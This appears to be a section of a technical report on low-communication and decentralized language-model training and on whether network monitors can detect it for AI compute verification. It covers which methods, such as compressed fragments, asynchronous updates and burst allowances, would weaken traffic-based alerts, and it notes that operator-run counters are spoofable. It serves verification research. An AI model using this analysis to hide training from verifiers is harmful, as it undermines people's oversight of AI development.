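Peng and colleagues introduced DeMo in 2024. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues describe it as using a discrete cosine transform to find the fast-moving components of an update and sending only those. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, so a few large waves can stand in for many values. Because DeMo uses an all-gather, its actual saving with many workers also falls short of the nominal compression ratio.

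### Uneven chips and hardware failures

Asynchronous training mainly addresses idle time. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used Decoupled DiLoCo on two kinds of Google TPUs to test three ways of merging updates from workers of different speeds. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with eight workers. The slowest workers were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of artificial variation.

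| When the syncer merges updates | Time spent on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight workers have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one has reported, plus a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Fully independent updates eliminated idle time but badly damaged the model. In that run, the syncer usually merged one worker's update at a time. Adding a short wait restored almost all of the quality without slowing training, because the wait fit into time the exchange left unused. The result supports the earlier prediction that well-tuned asynchronous training keeps exchanges fairly close together. A monitor that looks for roughly simultaneous exchanges may therefore still detect such training, since scattering the updates completely lowers the model's quality.

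Failures cause a different kind of idle time. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The researchers simulated the timing of failures at that scale, then removed workers or reduced the batch at the corresponding moments in a real run on a much smaller cluster.

The baseline was an elastic form of data parallelism, which pauses to reorganize after a failure and then continues on the remaining chips. In the simulation, it spent 58 percent of the allocated time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers, where a failure stopped only the worker it hit. The baseline would therefore take about 50 percent longer to do the same amount of useful work. With 150,000 simulated chips, the difference was much smaller, at 88 percent for the baseline and 98 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo.

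The main experiment trained a 5-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens of text and images, with eight workers and an interval of 24 steps. Without failures, data parallelism scored 70.1 on text and 58.7 on images, while Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 and 58.8. Under the heaviest failures, data parallelism scored 69.7 and 59.4, and Decoupled DiLoCo 69.8 and 58.6. These differences are about as large as those between runs of the same method, so they show no clear disadvantage for Decoupled DiLoCo. But benchmark averages are less sensitive than loss, and Decoupled DiLoCo could need several percent more tokens to match data parallelism without a visible difference in these scores.

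The number of training tokens may matter too. For the 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower than data parallelism on text after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1), but slightly higher after 260 billion and 1.3 trillion. A short training run could therefore overstate how much the method would lower scores in a long one.

Mixture-of-experts models trained this way performed about as well as those trained with data parallelism. After 170 billion tokens, a model with 2.8 billion active parameters averaged 67.9 on text and 55.1 on images, compared with 68.4 and 54.9 for data parallelism. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also report comparable performance at 3.8 billion active parameters. Such models could have been harder to train this way because each worker can only balance its own share of the data. To keep all experts in use, training adds a loss term that rewards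 spreading tokens evenly among them.

### Averaging only approximately

Koneputugodage and colleagues reduce the time workers spend waiting for DiLoCo's all-reduce by splitting the exchange in two. Workers average their parameters from the previous round in the background while they take the next H steps. They can also average their new pseudo-gradients in random pairs before the outer step, but they have to wait for this second exchange. The workers' parameters stay close but no longer become identical.

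With eight workers, H = 100 and 10 billion tokens, the background exchange alone gave a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 18.65 for ordinary DiLoCo. Adding the paired exchange lowered it to 18.80. The ranking was the same after 30 billion tokens, with perplexities of 15.91 for the background exchange alone, 15.52 for ordinary DiLoCo and 15.60 for the two exchanges together.

On a simulated link of 200 megabits per second, the background exchange alone kept the chips busy 100 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for ordinary DiLoCo. Judging by the two run lengths, it would reach a perplexity of 18.65 in about a third less time than ordinary DiLoCo, even though it would need about 25 percent more tokens. A comparison of perplexity alone would favor ordinary DiLoCo because it leaves out the time saved.

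These gains depend on the link's speed. At 100 megabits per second, the background exchange takes longer than the 100 training steps in a round, so the chips are busy only 56 percent of the time. At 200 megabits per second, the exchange takes about 90 steps, so the link carries data for roughly nine-tenths of every round and an observer would see nearly continuous traffic instead of bursts.

Unlike the other methods, paired exchanges also make each worker's communication partners less stable. A worker exchanges data with a different partner from round to round, but over many rounds the traffic stays within the same small group.

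Results were again worse with more workers. With 16 workers and the same total batch, ordinary DiLoCo's extra loss over synchronous training rose from 0.06 to 0.15. When those workers relied on random pairs for both exchanges, the extra loss rose to about 0.26.

### After pretraining

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that the damage became most visible after pretraining. The researchers used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, to pretrain a model of about 550 million parameters on educational web text, with eight workers and an interval of 100 steps. They then trained the model further on dialogues and fine-tuned it, with an interval of 30 steps in these later stages.

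The fine-tuned DiLoCo model answered 24.7 percent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 33.0 percent for the synchronous model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so the DiLoCo model did no better than random guessing. On ARC-Easy, it scored 24.0 percent, compared with 43.6 percent for the synchronous model. A third run used DiLoCo only for pretraining and synchronized at every step afterward, but its scores on both tests stayed below 25 percent.

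Acker and colleagues conclude that infrequent exchange causes a drift in how the model represents language that later training cannot repair. They infer this from scores and loss curves and do not measure the representations. A simpler explanation is that the DiLoCo model was already much worse when fine-tuning began. Its pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 above that of the synchronous model. In the one-billion-parameter runs on Dolma, a gap of 0.15 corresponded to a fourfold difference in training data.

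They describe this gap as consistent with earlier scaling results, but Charles and colleagues measured a penalty of only 0.045 for a 550-million-parameter model trained with eight workers, using a shorter interval and different data. Koneputugodage and colleagues used the same interval, number of workers and total batch as the nanochat study and measured a penalty of 0.06 for a larger model. Something specific to the nanochat set-up may have harmed pretraining. One candidate is the inner optimizer, since nanochat combines AdamW with a newer method called Muon, while the other two studies used AdamW alone.

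The nanochat study does not prove that DiLoCo itself harms fine-tuning, because it did not include a synchronous model stopped early at the same loss as the DiLoCo model and then fine-tuned for comparison. Its result is a warning that a loss curve can look smooth while the model is too weak for the next stage of training.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the question on larger models and found no general damage. They took three 5-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on one trillion tokens, and fine-tuned them the same way.

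| Benchmark | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| Several languages (GMMLU) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

They attribute the difference from nanochat to pretraining, which left their models with no deficit to carry over. The table fits that explanation, although both Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about three points worse on knowledge. The gain in mathematics is hard to interpret because the two Decoupled DiLoCo models differ by almost seven points. Each condition had only one model, so small losses in particular skills remain possible.

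### Savings and costs compared

The next table compares the main experiments against synchronous data parallelism. "Communication saved" means the reduction in volume, and a plus sign means a higher loss.

| Method and set-up | Communication saved | Cost in loss or scores | Time chips spend on useful work, with and without the method | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo: 150 million parameters, 8 workers, H = 500, C4 | 500 times | −0.02, or +0.02 against a slower baseline | Not measured | Not tested |
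| DiLoCo: 10 billion parameters, 2 or 4 workers, H = 30, C4 | Over 100 times | −0.004 with 2 workers, +0.006 with 4 | Simulated for other intervals | Not tested |
| DiLoCo: 1.5 billion parameters, 8 workers, H = 100, FineWeb | About 100 times | +0.06 | 53% and 1% at 200 Mbit/s | Not tested |
| Streaming DiLoCo: 1 billion parameters, 2 workers, H = 100, 4-bit values, Dolma | 400 times | None measurable | 77% and 0.6% at 1 Gbit/s | Not tested |
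| Factored Gossip DiLoCo, background exchange only: 1.5 billion parameters, 8 workers, H = 100, FineWeb | About 100 times | +0.10 | 100% and 1% at 200 Mbit/s | Not tested |
| Decoupled DiLoCo: 5 billion parameters, 8 workers, H = 24, text and images | About 24 times with 16-bit values | Average scores within 0.3 points | 88% and 58% under heavy simulated failures | Mixed |
| DiLoCo in nanochat: 550 million parameters, 8 workers, H = 100, educational web text | About 100 times | +0.15 to +0.20 | Not measured | Much worse |

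The largest reductions in communication and the most demanding test conditions come from different experiments. Streaming DiLoCo's 400-fold reduction comes from an experiment with two workers. Decoupled DiLoCo was tested with 4-bit values, asynchronous workers and simulated failures together on a 2-billion-parameter model, but its results after fine-tuning come from a separate experiment with a 5-billion-parameter model. Koneputugodage and colleagues deliberately left out compression and stale updates to isolate the effect of approximate averaging.

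None of these experiments combines sparse updates with asynchronous workers, or approximate averaging with a mixture-of-experts model. None tests an interval of several hundred steps on a model above 1.5 billion parameters, or more than 16 workers on a model above one billion. They also don't test the effect of fine-tuning after training with sparse updates or approximate averaging. Multiplying the separate savings would therefore describe a combined training run, but these studies haven't measured how many extra tokens such a run would need or how much quality it would lose.

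## What runs over slow links achieved in practice

Most of the controlled experiments used simulated slow links, but since 2024 several groups have trained language models across distant sites, usually over the public internet. Their reports give the time spent exchanging data and the quality of the finished model but include few traffic measurements, so some of the volumes here are calculated from the model size and the algorithm.

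### Two early runs

In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four DiLoCo workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each worker was a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and the links between workers carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The workers averaged their pseudo-gradients every 500 steps, after about 67.5 minutes of training. The averaging took about five minutes, or 6.9 percent of each cycle. The faster machines also had to wait for the slowest, even though all had the same type of chip.

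At two bytes per value, each worker would send about 3.3 gigabytes per exchange. An observer on the internet link would see a transfer of this size, similar to a film download, every 72 minutes.

The long interval made the model worse. With these settings, the model reached a perplexity of 11.14, compared with 10.52 for data parallelism and 10.76 for DiLoCo with an interval of 125 steps. The 500-step run had only 88 exchanges, which fits the earlier evidence that the number of exchanges matters as well as the interval.

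Jaghouar and colleagues also cautioned that the method's benefit depends on the length of the run. On a model with 150 million parameters, eight workers matched data parallelism after 88,000 steps, with perplexities of 13.73 and 13.68. After half as many steps, eight workers were clearly behind, and four would have made better use of the chips. With this method, adding workers doesn't speed up early training the way it does in data parallelism.

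Later in 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens in 42 days. As Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe, 30 contributors provided machines on three continents, with up to 14 machines and 112 H100 chips training at once. Links between them carried at most 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. The workers exchanged 8-bit values every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. Exchange times depended on geography:

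| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Time chips spend computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% |

The report gives a 400-fold saving in communication relative to 32-bit gradients, which is a 200-fold saving relative to the 16-bit gradients assumed in the earlier examples. With 14 workers, each would still send almost 19 gigabytes per exchange.

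The machines exchanged these data directly in a ring, over a virtual private network that encrypted the traffic. Some of the traffic was not part of the DiLoCo algorithm. Every machine sent a signal every two seconds to show it was still running, and a new machine needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy the model from another one while the rest paused. The software also kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to avoid slow ones, so a machine's neighbors could change.

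INTELLECT-1, trained on one trillion tokens, scored 37.5 percent on MMLU. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, trained conventionally on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored below both. These comparisons cannot isolate DiLoCo's effect on performance because the models were trained on different data. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by the research organization Epoch AI, rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time trained with a similar amount of computation.

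### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* describes the training of a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 took, and about 1/200 of the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order.

Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join without permission. At least 70 participants joined, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. A validator program ran quick checks on every participant, tested a sample of the submitted updates to see whether they lowered the model's loss, and selected up to 20 updates per round.

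The workers used SparseLoCo and exchanged data every 30 steps. From every block of 4,096 values, a worker sent 64, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. Sending one value in 64, at 14 bits instead of 32, gives a compression ratio of 64 × 32/14, or about 146, which matches the reported figure. Like the figure for INTELLECT-1, this ratio assumes the uncompressed values are 32-bit. Relative to 16-bit values, it is 73. Neither ratio includes the saving from exchanging data only every 30 steps.

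Each round allowed 20 minutes for training, and the exchange of updates took another 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. The paper gives this result for links limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but those speeds are too slow to exchange the updates in 70 seconds. Uploading a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take 145 seconds, and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. If the chips waited for every transfer at the stated speeds, they would compute only a little over 60 percent of the time. The unit may be mislabeled, since the downloads would take about 75 seconds if the limits were in megabytes, and some of the transfer may also have happened during the 20 minutes of training. The run is therefore better evidence for training over the internet in general than for training at the stated speeds.

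The updates did not travel directly between workers. Each participant uploaded its update to an online storage service run by Cloudflare, and the others downloaded the selected updates from there. Traffic at a single site would therefore look quite different from a ring all-reduce:

- The site would exchange data with a storage company that many unrelated customers also use, so the addresses would not reveal the other workers.
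- With 20 contributors, it would download about 19 times as much as it uploaded, whereas a worker in a ring sends as much as it receives.
- Uploads could finish at different times, although the fixed training window would keep them fairly close together.

The traffic would still be somewhat regular, because a new round began about every 21 minutes and the updates should all have been about the same size. The storage company could also see transfers from all participants at once, which none of the three observers described earlier could do from a single site. These are inferences from the design rather than measurements of its traffic.

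The finished model performed about as well as two conventionally trained models of similar size.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not fully controlled. The model's MMLU score was only 62.5, below both competitors, until a final training phase of about 14 billion tokens that included instructions, code and mathematics. The final score therefore reflects the choice of data as much as the training method.

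The run also provides some evidence on fine-tuning after sparse updates, which the controlled experiments did not test. The fine-tuned version scored 67.4 on MMLU, compared with 67.9 for K2's chat version and 63.1 for LLaMA-2's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 63.9, between LLaMA-2's 52.2 and K2's 79.0. It showed nothing like the collapse in the nanochat study, but there is no synchronous model trained on the same data to compare it with.

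### Consumer hardware and supercomputers

In the runs described so far, each worker held a full copy of the model and sent only updates over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run thataimed split the model itself between machines. It trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The model was divided into seven pipeline stages, so machines sent intermediate results and their gradients over the internet throughout training. The software compressed this data about a hundredfold. Machines that held the same stage averaged a small fraction of their parameters from time to time, in the background.

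Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of available computing power, the system processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. Its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run.

When planning the run, Avraham and colleagues estimated that a worker might need about 113 megabits per second, and they required at least 200 to join. About 40 of the 113 are for intermediate results, and the rest is for periodic averaging that lasts about ten seconds. An observer would therefore see a nearly continuous stream with modest peaks, without the long gaps between transmissions seen in DiLoCo. Inference on a model divided in the same way would also send intermediate results over the internet, so a steady stream alone would not be enough to identify training.

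Reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own scored answers to tasks, produces another traffic pattern. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), many machines only generated answers. They received updated parameters through a tree of file servers and sent back text, so the large transfers mostly went toward these machines.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes the least successful of these runs, although it used the most powerful machines. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on three supercomputers in Europe and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometers apart. The sites ran DiLoCo and exchanged updates through a central server every 100 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for centralized training on the same number of tokens. Its loss was about 0.21 higher, more than three times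 the increase that Koneputugodage and colleagues measured at the same interval with a larger model and more data.

A run on only two of the supercomputers took 19 hours and 48 minutes and reached a perplexity of 37.5. Centralized training on one of them took 5 hours and 41 minutes. In one test of the two-site set-up, the faster site sat idle for 75 percent of each training phase, waiting for the slower one. Giving the faster site more work per step reduced its idle time to 8 percent.

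Palanciyan and colleagues also measured how long the exchange took with two workers at one of the facilities. Transfers and saving the model took about 110 seconds per round, however many training steps the round included. That was 32 percent of each round's time at 100 steps, 5.7 percent at 1,000 and 3.1 percent at 2,000. They did not measure how such long intervals between exchanges would affect this model's quality. They call training across facilities "operational rather than competitive" because it lets researchers combine small grants of computer time but is slower and produces a worse model.

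### How the runs compare

The compute figures marked "about" are estimates based on the numbers of parameters and tokens. The range for OpenDiLoCo depends on the length of its text sequences and assumes 44,000 steps per worker.

| | OpenDiLoCo | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Three supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion | 0.6 billion |
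| Operations | about 2 to 5 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^22 | about 4.8 × 10^23 | about 2.6 × 10^22 | about 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Sites | 4 cloud machines | Up to 14 machines from 30 contributors | Up to 20 contributors per round | 330 contributed machines over the run | 3 public research facilities |
| Link speed | 127–935 Mbit/s | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | 110 Mbit/s up and 500 down as stated, but doubtful | At least 200 Mbit/s | Not reported |
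| Time between exchanges | 67.5 min | 38 min | 20 min | Nearly continuous | About 4 min in the test at one facility |
| Time per exchange | 5 min | 2 to 8 min | 70 s | In the background | Just under 2 min in the same test |
| Time spent computing | 93% | 83–96% | 94.5% | Not comparable; 63% of a central cluster's efficiency | 68% in the same test |
| Quality against central training | Perplexity 11.14 against 10.52 | Mixed against older models | Similar to K2 and LLaMA-2-70B | Loss close to reference run | Perplexity 34.7 against 28.2 |

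The runs show that training over slow links can work with many owners, unreliable machines and a model of more than 70 billion parameters, and that chips can spend most of their time computing. But the share of time spent computing doesn't account for any extra tokens the model needs or, in some reports, the time that fast sites wait for slow ones.

None of the developers who trained models over slow links tested whether a monitor could recognize the training from its traffic. They ran the training openly, with public dashboards for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B and a public blockchain that recorded Covenant-72B's participants. They had no need to keep the traffic inconspicuous, so regular exchanges in these runs do not prove that regularity is unavoidable.

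### The gap to the largest models

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while computation for frontier models, the most capable of their time, had recently grown about fivefold a year. But at the end of 2025 the largest internet runs had used only between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousand times fewer than the training of models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, whose developers published their report a few months later, falls within that range, so their claim that it is the largest such run by computation depends on how one counts the earlier ones.

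The gap in computing speed may be larger than the survey suggests. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. But the run's settings imply about 200 million tokens per 21-minute round, which works out to only 7 × 10^16 operations per second. By that measure, the data center was more than 4,000 times faster.

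If both growth rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers this unlikely before 2030, because the networks would have to attract far more chips. Comparisons with the volunteer project Folding@home and with Bitcoin suggest that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Epoch AI also estimates that a run with 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation as a centralized one. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from scaling experiments by Charles and colleagues that stopped at eight workers.

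### Large laboratories

Some of the largest developers also train single models across several buildings or data centers, but the published accounts mostly describe fast private networks and ordinary synchronization.

Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, and Llama 4 and later models on more than 100,000 chips in several. Data parallelism runs between the buildings and synchronizes at every step. The links between buildings provide roughly a third to an eighth of the bandwidth that the chips could use, and 11.3 percent of all traffic crosses them. The buildings can exchange each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready, so the traffic overlaps with computation.

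Meta plans to extend training to regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. Even at that distance, Li and colleagues consider only "lossless solutions", so that network changes don't complicate work for the teams that tune and debug the models. This excludes local steps, lossy compression and stale updates. One option they discuss keeps the exchange of parameters inside each building and sends only gradients between buildings. This would reduce traffic on the long links, but every training step would still produce a synchronized exchange.

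Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers but does not disclose how many, according to the trade publication DCD. Google has described the training as synchronous, with data parallelism between large groups of chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google also used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo, but these accounts of Gemini describe neither method.

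It is less clear whether Microsoft or OpenAI trains with infrequent exchange between sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the network carries work for OpenAI and connects the sites by an optical backbone. Data Center Frontier reports in *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* that the backward pass stays within one site, while less urgent traffic crosses between sites. That would be compatible with infrequent exchange but does not establish it.

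On private networks like these, the full synchronization signature can remain on the links between buildings, but a verifier would need the company that operates the network to grant access.

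## Whether monitors still recognize low-communication training

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) trained a model with DiLoCo while a simple monitor checked the traffic between two machines, and the monitor raised an alert. This small experiment appears to be the only published test of a low-communication training method against a network monitor. The project also implemented the interconnect limit, which earlier work had justified by calculation, in working software. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for such limits, supervised the project.

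### DiLoCo on two machines

Each machine had two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the machines. A program on each machine read the network card's byte counters and reported them to a database every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then averaged the readings over five minutes, about 20 at a time.

They recorded synchronous training with Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. ZeRO-3 split each model among all four GPUs, so parameters and gradients crossed the link at every step. For inference, they ran three models, which generated text answers to questions, images and short videos. In the DiLoCo run, each machine was a worker that trained Llama 3.1 8B alone for 500 inner steps (H = 500), then averaged its pseudo-gradient with the other machine's.

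The monitor raised an alert when traffic stayed above 1 megabyte per second or exceeded 2 gigabytes within an hour.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines | Compared with the 1 MB/s alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 2 to 3 GB/s | 2,000 to 3,000 times as high |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | Spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with nothing in between | 150 to 200 times as high during a spike |
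| Image generation | Up to about 700 kB/s | 70% |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s | 1% |

Video generation produced less traffic than image generation, because the chips compute for longer between transfers.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. As expected from its algorithm, the traffic changed from a steady stream to occasional large bursts with no traffic between them. The bursts were still at least 15,000 times heavier than text inference traffic. The 100-fold reduction may not be typical. If both runs had taken the same number of steps and sent values of the same precision, synchronizing every 500 steps would have reduced the traffic at least 500-fold. The published totals do not explain why the reduction was smaller.

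The monitor recognized both kinds of training by the amount of data alone. Averaging hid the rhythm of synchronous training, which appeared as a flat line at about 2 gigabytes per second although the real traffic was a rapid series of bursts near the link's full speed. The test provides no evidence on whether frequency analysis like Alibaba's would also detect a DiLoCo run.

### Why the recorded spikes understate the bursts

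A pseudo-gradient with 8 billion values takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per value. Sending it at the link's full speed of 12.5 gigabytes per second takes about 1.3 seconds. A monitor that averages this burst over one 15-second interval records about 1.1 gigabytes per second, and a monitor that averages it over five minutes records about 0.05 gigabytes per second. All three rates are far above the alert level.

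The recorded spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second are therefore probably much lower than the true peaks. If they are five-minute averages, each spike contains 45 to 60 gigabytes, close to the two-way traffic of one exchange at four bytes per value. The whole run would then contain only about two exchanges, which is enough to show that a single exchange stands out against inference, but not that exchanges recur regularly.

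With coarse sampling, the first alert rule can miss a short burst because it compares the rate with the limit only at the end of each sampling period. The second rule uses the card's running byte total, which includes traffic between readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider alerts on volume much more reliable, partly because of this difference and because instantaneous rates are noisy. They estimate that a monitor with sub-millisecond precision would cost far more to build and adopt.

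Whether a monitor measures momentary rates or total traffic over a longer period matters more for DiLoCo than for synchronous training. Synchronous training exchanges data every few seconds, so a monitor that misses one burst can soon detect another. When DiLoCo's exchanges are half an hour or more apart, a rule based on momentary rates has few chances to detect them, but an hourly total of bytes still includes the whole exchange.

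### Setting the alert level

Sarbakysh and Moskvin present their alert levels as specific to their models and machines, and their measurements show why. The image generator handled one request every two seconds and produced 700 kilobytes of traffic per second, or about 1.4 megabytes per image. Doubling the request rate would push traffic above 1 megabyte per second. Even at the tested rate, an hour of uninterrupted generation would produce 2.5 gigabytes of traffic, enough to break the hourly rule. An ordinary image service could therefore trigger both alerts.

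A larger text service could also exceed a fixed limit of 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the traffic of a group of 72 chips that serves DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, the group would exchange about 1.4 megabytes per second with the outside.

The training traffic for such a model grows much more. Its gradient is about 1.34 terabytes, so a group that sends and receives one gradient in every 10-second step transfers about 270 gigabytes per second. Averaging every 500 steps instead would reduce this to roughly 0.5 gigabytes per second, which is still more than 350 times the estimated inference traffic. By this calculation, an alert threshold suited to the inference service could detect plain DiLoCo at production scale, although nobody has measured this at that scale.

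Reasonable limits can differ widely. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* recommends 125 megabytes per second for a group of 72 chips, though the design is unbuilt and untested and its estimates are AI-generated. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second, or about 0.1 to 1.3 megabytes per second, with the two sides negotiating a higher limit if the operator can demonstrate a need.

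Loading a model is a harder case for any such limit. Before a machine can answer questions, it has to receive the model's parameters, and this exceeded the limit in the test. The text model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Loading them once would move more data than the entire DiLoCo run exchanged.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest several remedies: judging the total over a longer time, allowing infrequent bursts, or sending the parameters through a server that the verifier trusts. A general allowance for infrequent bursts would permit DiLoCo's traffic as well as model loading, so it would make the monitor worse at detecting low-communication training. The trusted server avoids this problem because the verifier checks what is being loaded. The direction of traffic also helps distinguish loading from training, since loading sends data one way, while workers that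 average their updates both send and receive.

An alert and a hard cap also have different effects. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a cap of 1 megabyte per second to keep forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. At that speed, a 16-gigabyte exchange takes about four and a half hours. Synchronous training would face this delay at every step, so 400 steps would take at least 74 days. DiLoCo would face it only once every 500 steps. A cap might therefore fail to prevent DiLoCo training even if a monitor can detect it. Researchers dispute how much caps would slow low-communication training at larger scale.

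### What the prototype did not cover

The DiLoCo run used full-size, synchronous exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test fragments, compression or asynchronous updates, though they name Streaming DiLoCo as a method that may need even less communication. They also did not test Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard had announced three months earlier. Their alert rules depend on volume and burst size, the two features that fragments and compression together weaken most. Asynchronous updates alone should affect these rules less, so the result for plain DiLoCo should apply better to variants that add only those updates, but further measurements are needed to establish how well it applies to any variant.

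The set-up also differed from a large data center, as it had only four GPUs and ordinary Ethernet, without the fast links that usually connect chips inside a training machine. The slower internal links probably made training slower and its exchanges less frequent than on a modern cluster, so the traffic of a real run could stand out more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect similar results on better hardware, and they rank repeating the experiment on representative machines as the first next step.

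Each inference model fit inside one machine, which matters more for false alarms. The text model's 140 gigabytes just fit into the machine's 160 gigabytes of GPU memory, so its internal traffic never crossed the monitored link. Production services often spread one copy of a model over several machines, and a monitor would have to be placed outside that whole group to avoid recording the traffic between them.

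Other parts of production inference could also add traffic. The test left out techniques such as key-value caching, in which a service stores intermediate results from a conversation to avoid recomputing them. Some services move these results between machines, and the prototype was not tested on distinguishing those transfers from training. Data centers also run experiments that resemble neither a full training run nor a public service, and some use the same chips for other work, such as weather simulation. The test cannot provide a false-alarm rate because it covered only three inference workloads and did not passively monitor a real site.

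Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an interconnect limit may not be effective against reinforcement learning or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and they leave the analysis to later work. Reinforcement learning combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training, so much of its work needs no exchange of gradients. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, and workers need to exchange updates only for those.

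### Who controls the counters

The operator ran the monitoring program and reported the results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls both the measurement and how it reaches the verifier. Their protocol requires the operator to vouch that the program covers every link between machines and that nobody has altered the readings. At the weakest level, the operator only promises this, while at a stronger level, security hardware in the machines would confirm it cryptographically. The prototype had no such hardware and monitored only the main network card and the internal connections, not other cards or management networks.

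How serious this is depends on the observer. A cloud provider can apply the same rules without trusting anyone's report, because it can count bytes at its own switches, which the customer does not control. Self-reported counters prove little to an outside verifier who expects the operator to cheat. The prototype is more useful to that verifier as a demonstration of what honest counters would show. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see it as a confidence-building measure within one country, and estimate that engineers could deploy the basic software in a couple of person-weeks.

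A device that the verifier trusts could take the measurements instead. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of such a device, which copies the traffic on a link and stores a short digital fingerprint of each packet. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets had the sizes common in data centers, but not when they were very small. This approach would need roughly one server per monitored link. A programmable network card with hardware acceleration reached only about 162 gigabits per second. The fingerprints are mainly for checking later what data passed, and only counting bytes would be easier.

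According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the same company has also prototyped a bandwidth limiter for individual server trays that runs on programmable network cards. They take its success as further support for interconnect limits. The prototype is evidence that hardware can enforce a limit, which their own software could not do securely. It is not evidence that the limit separates DiLoCo from inference.

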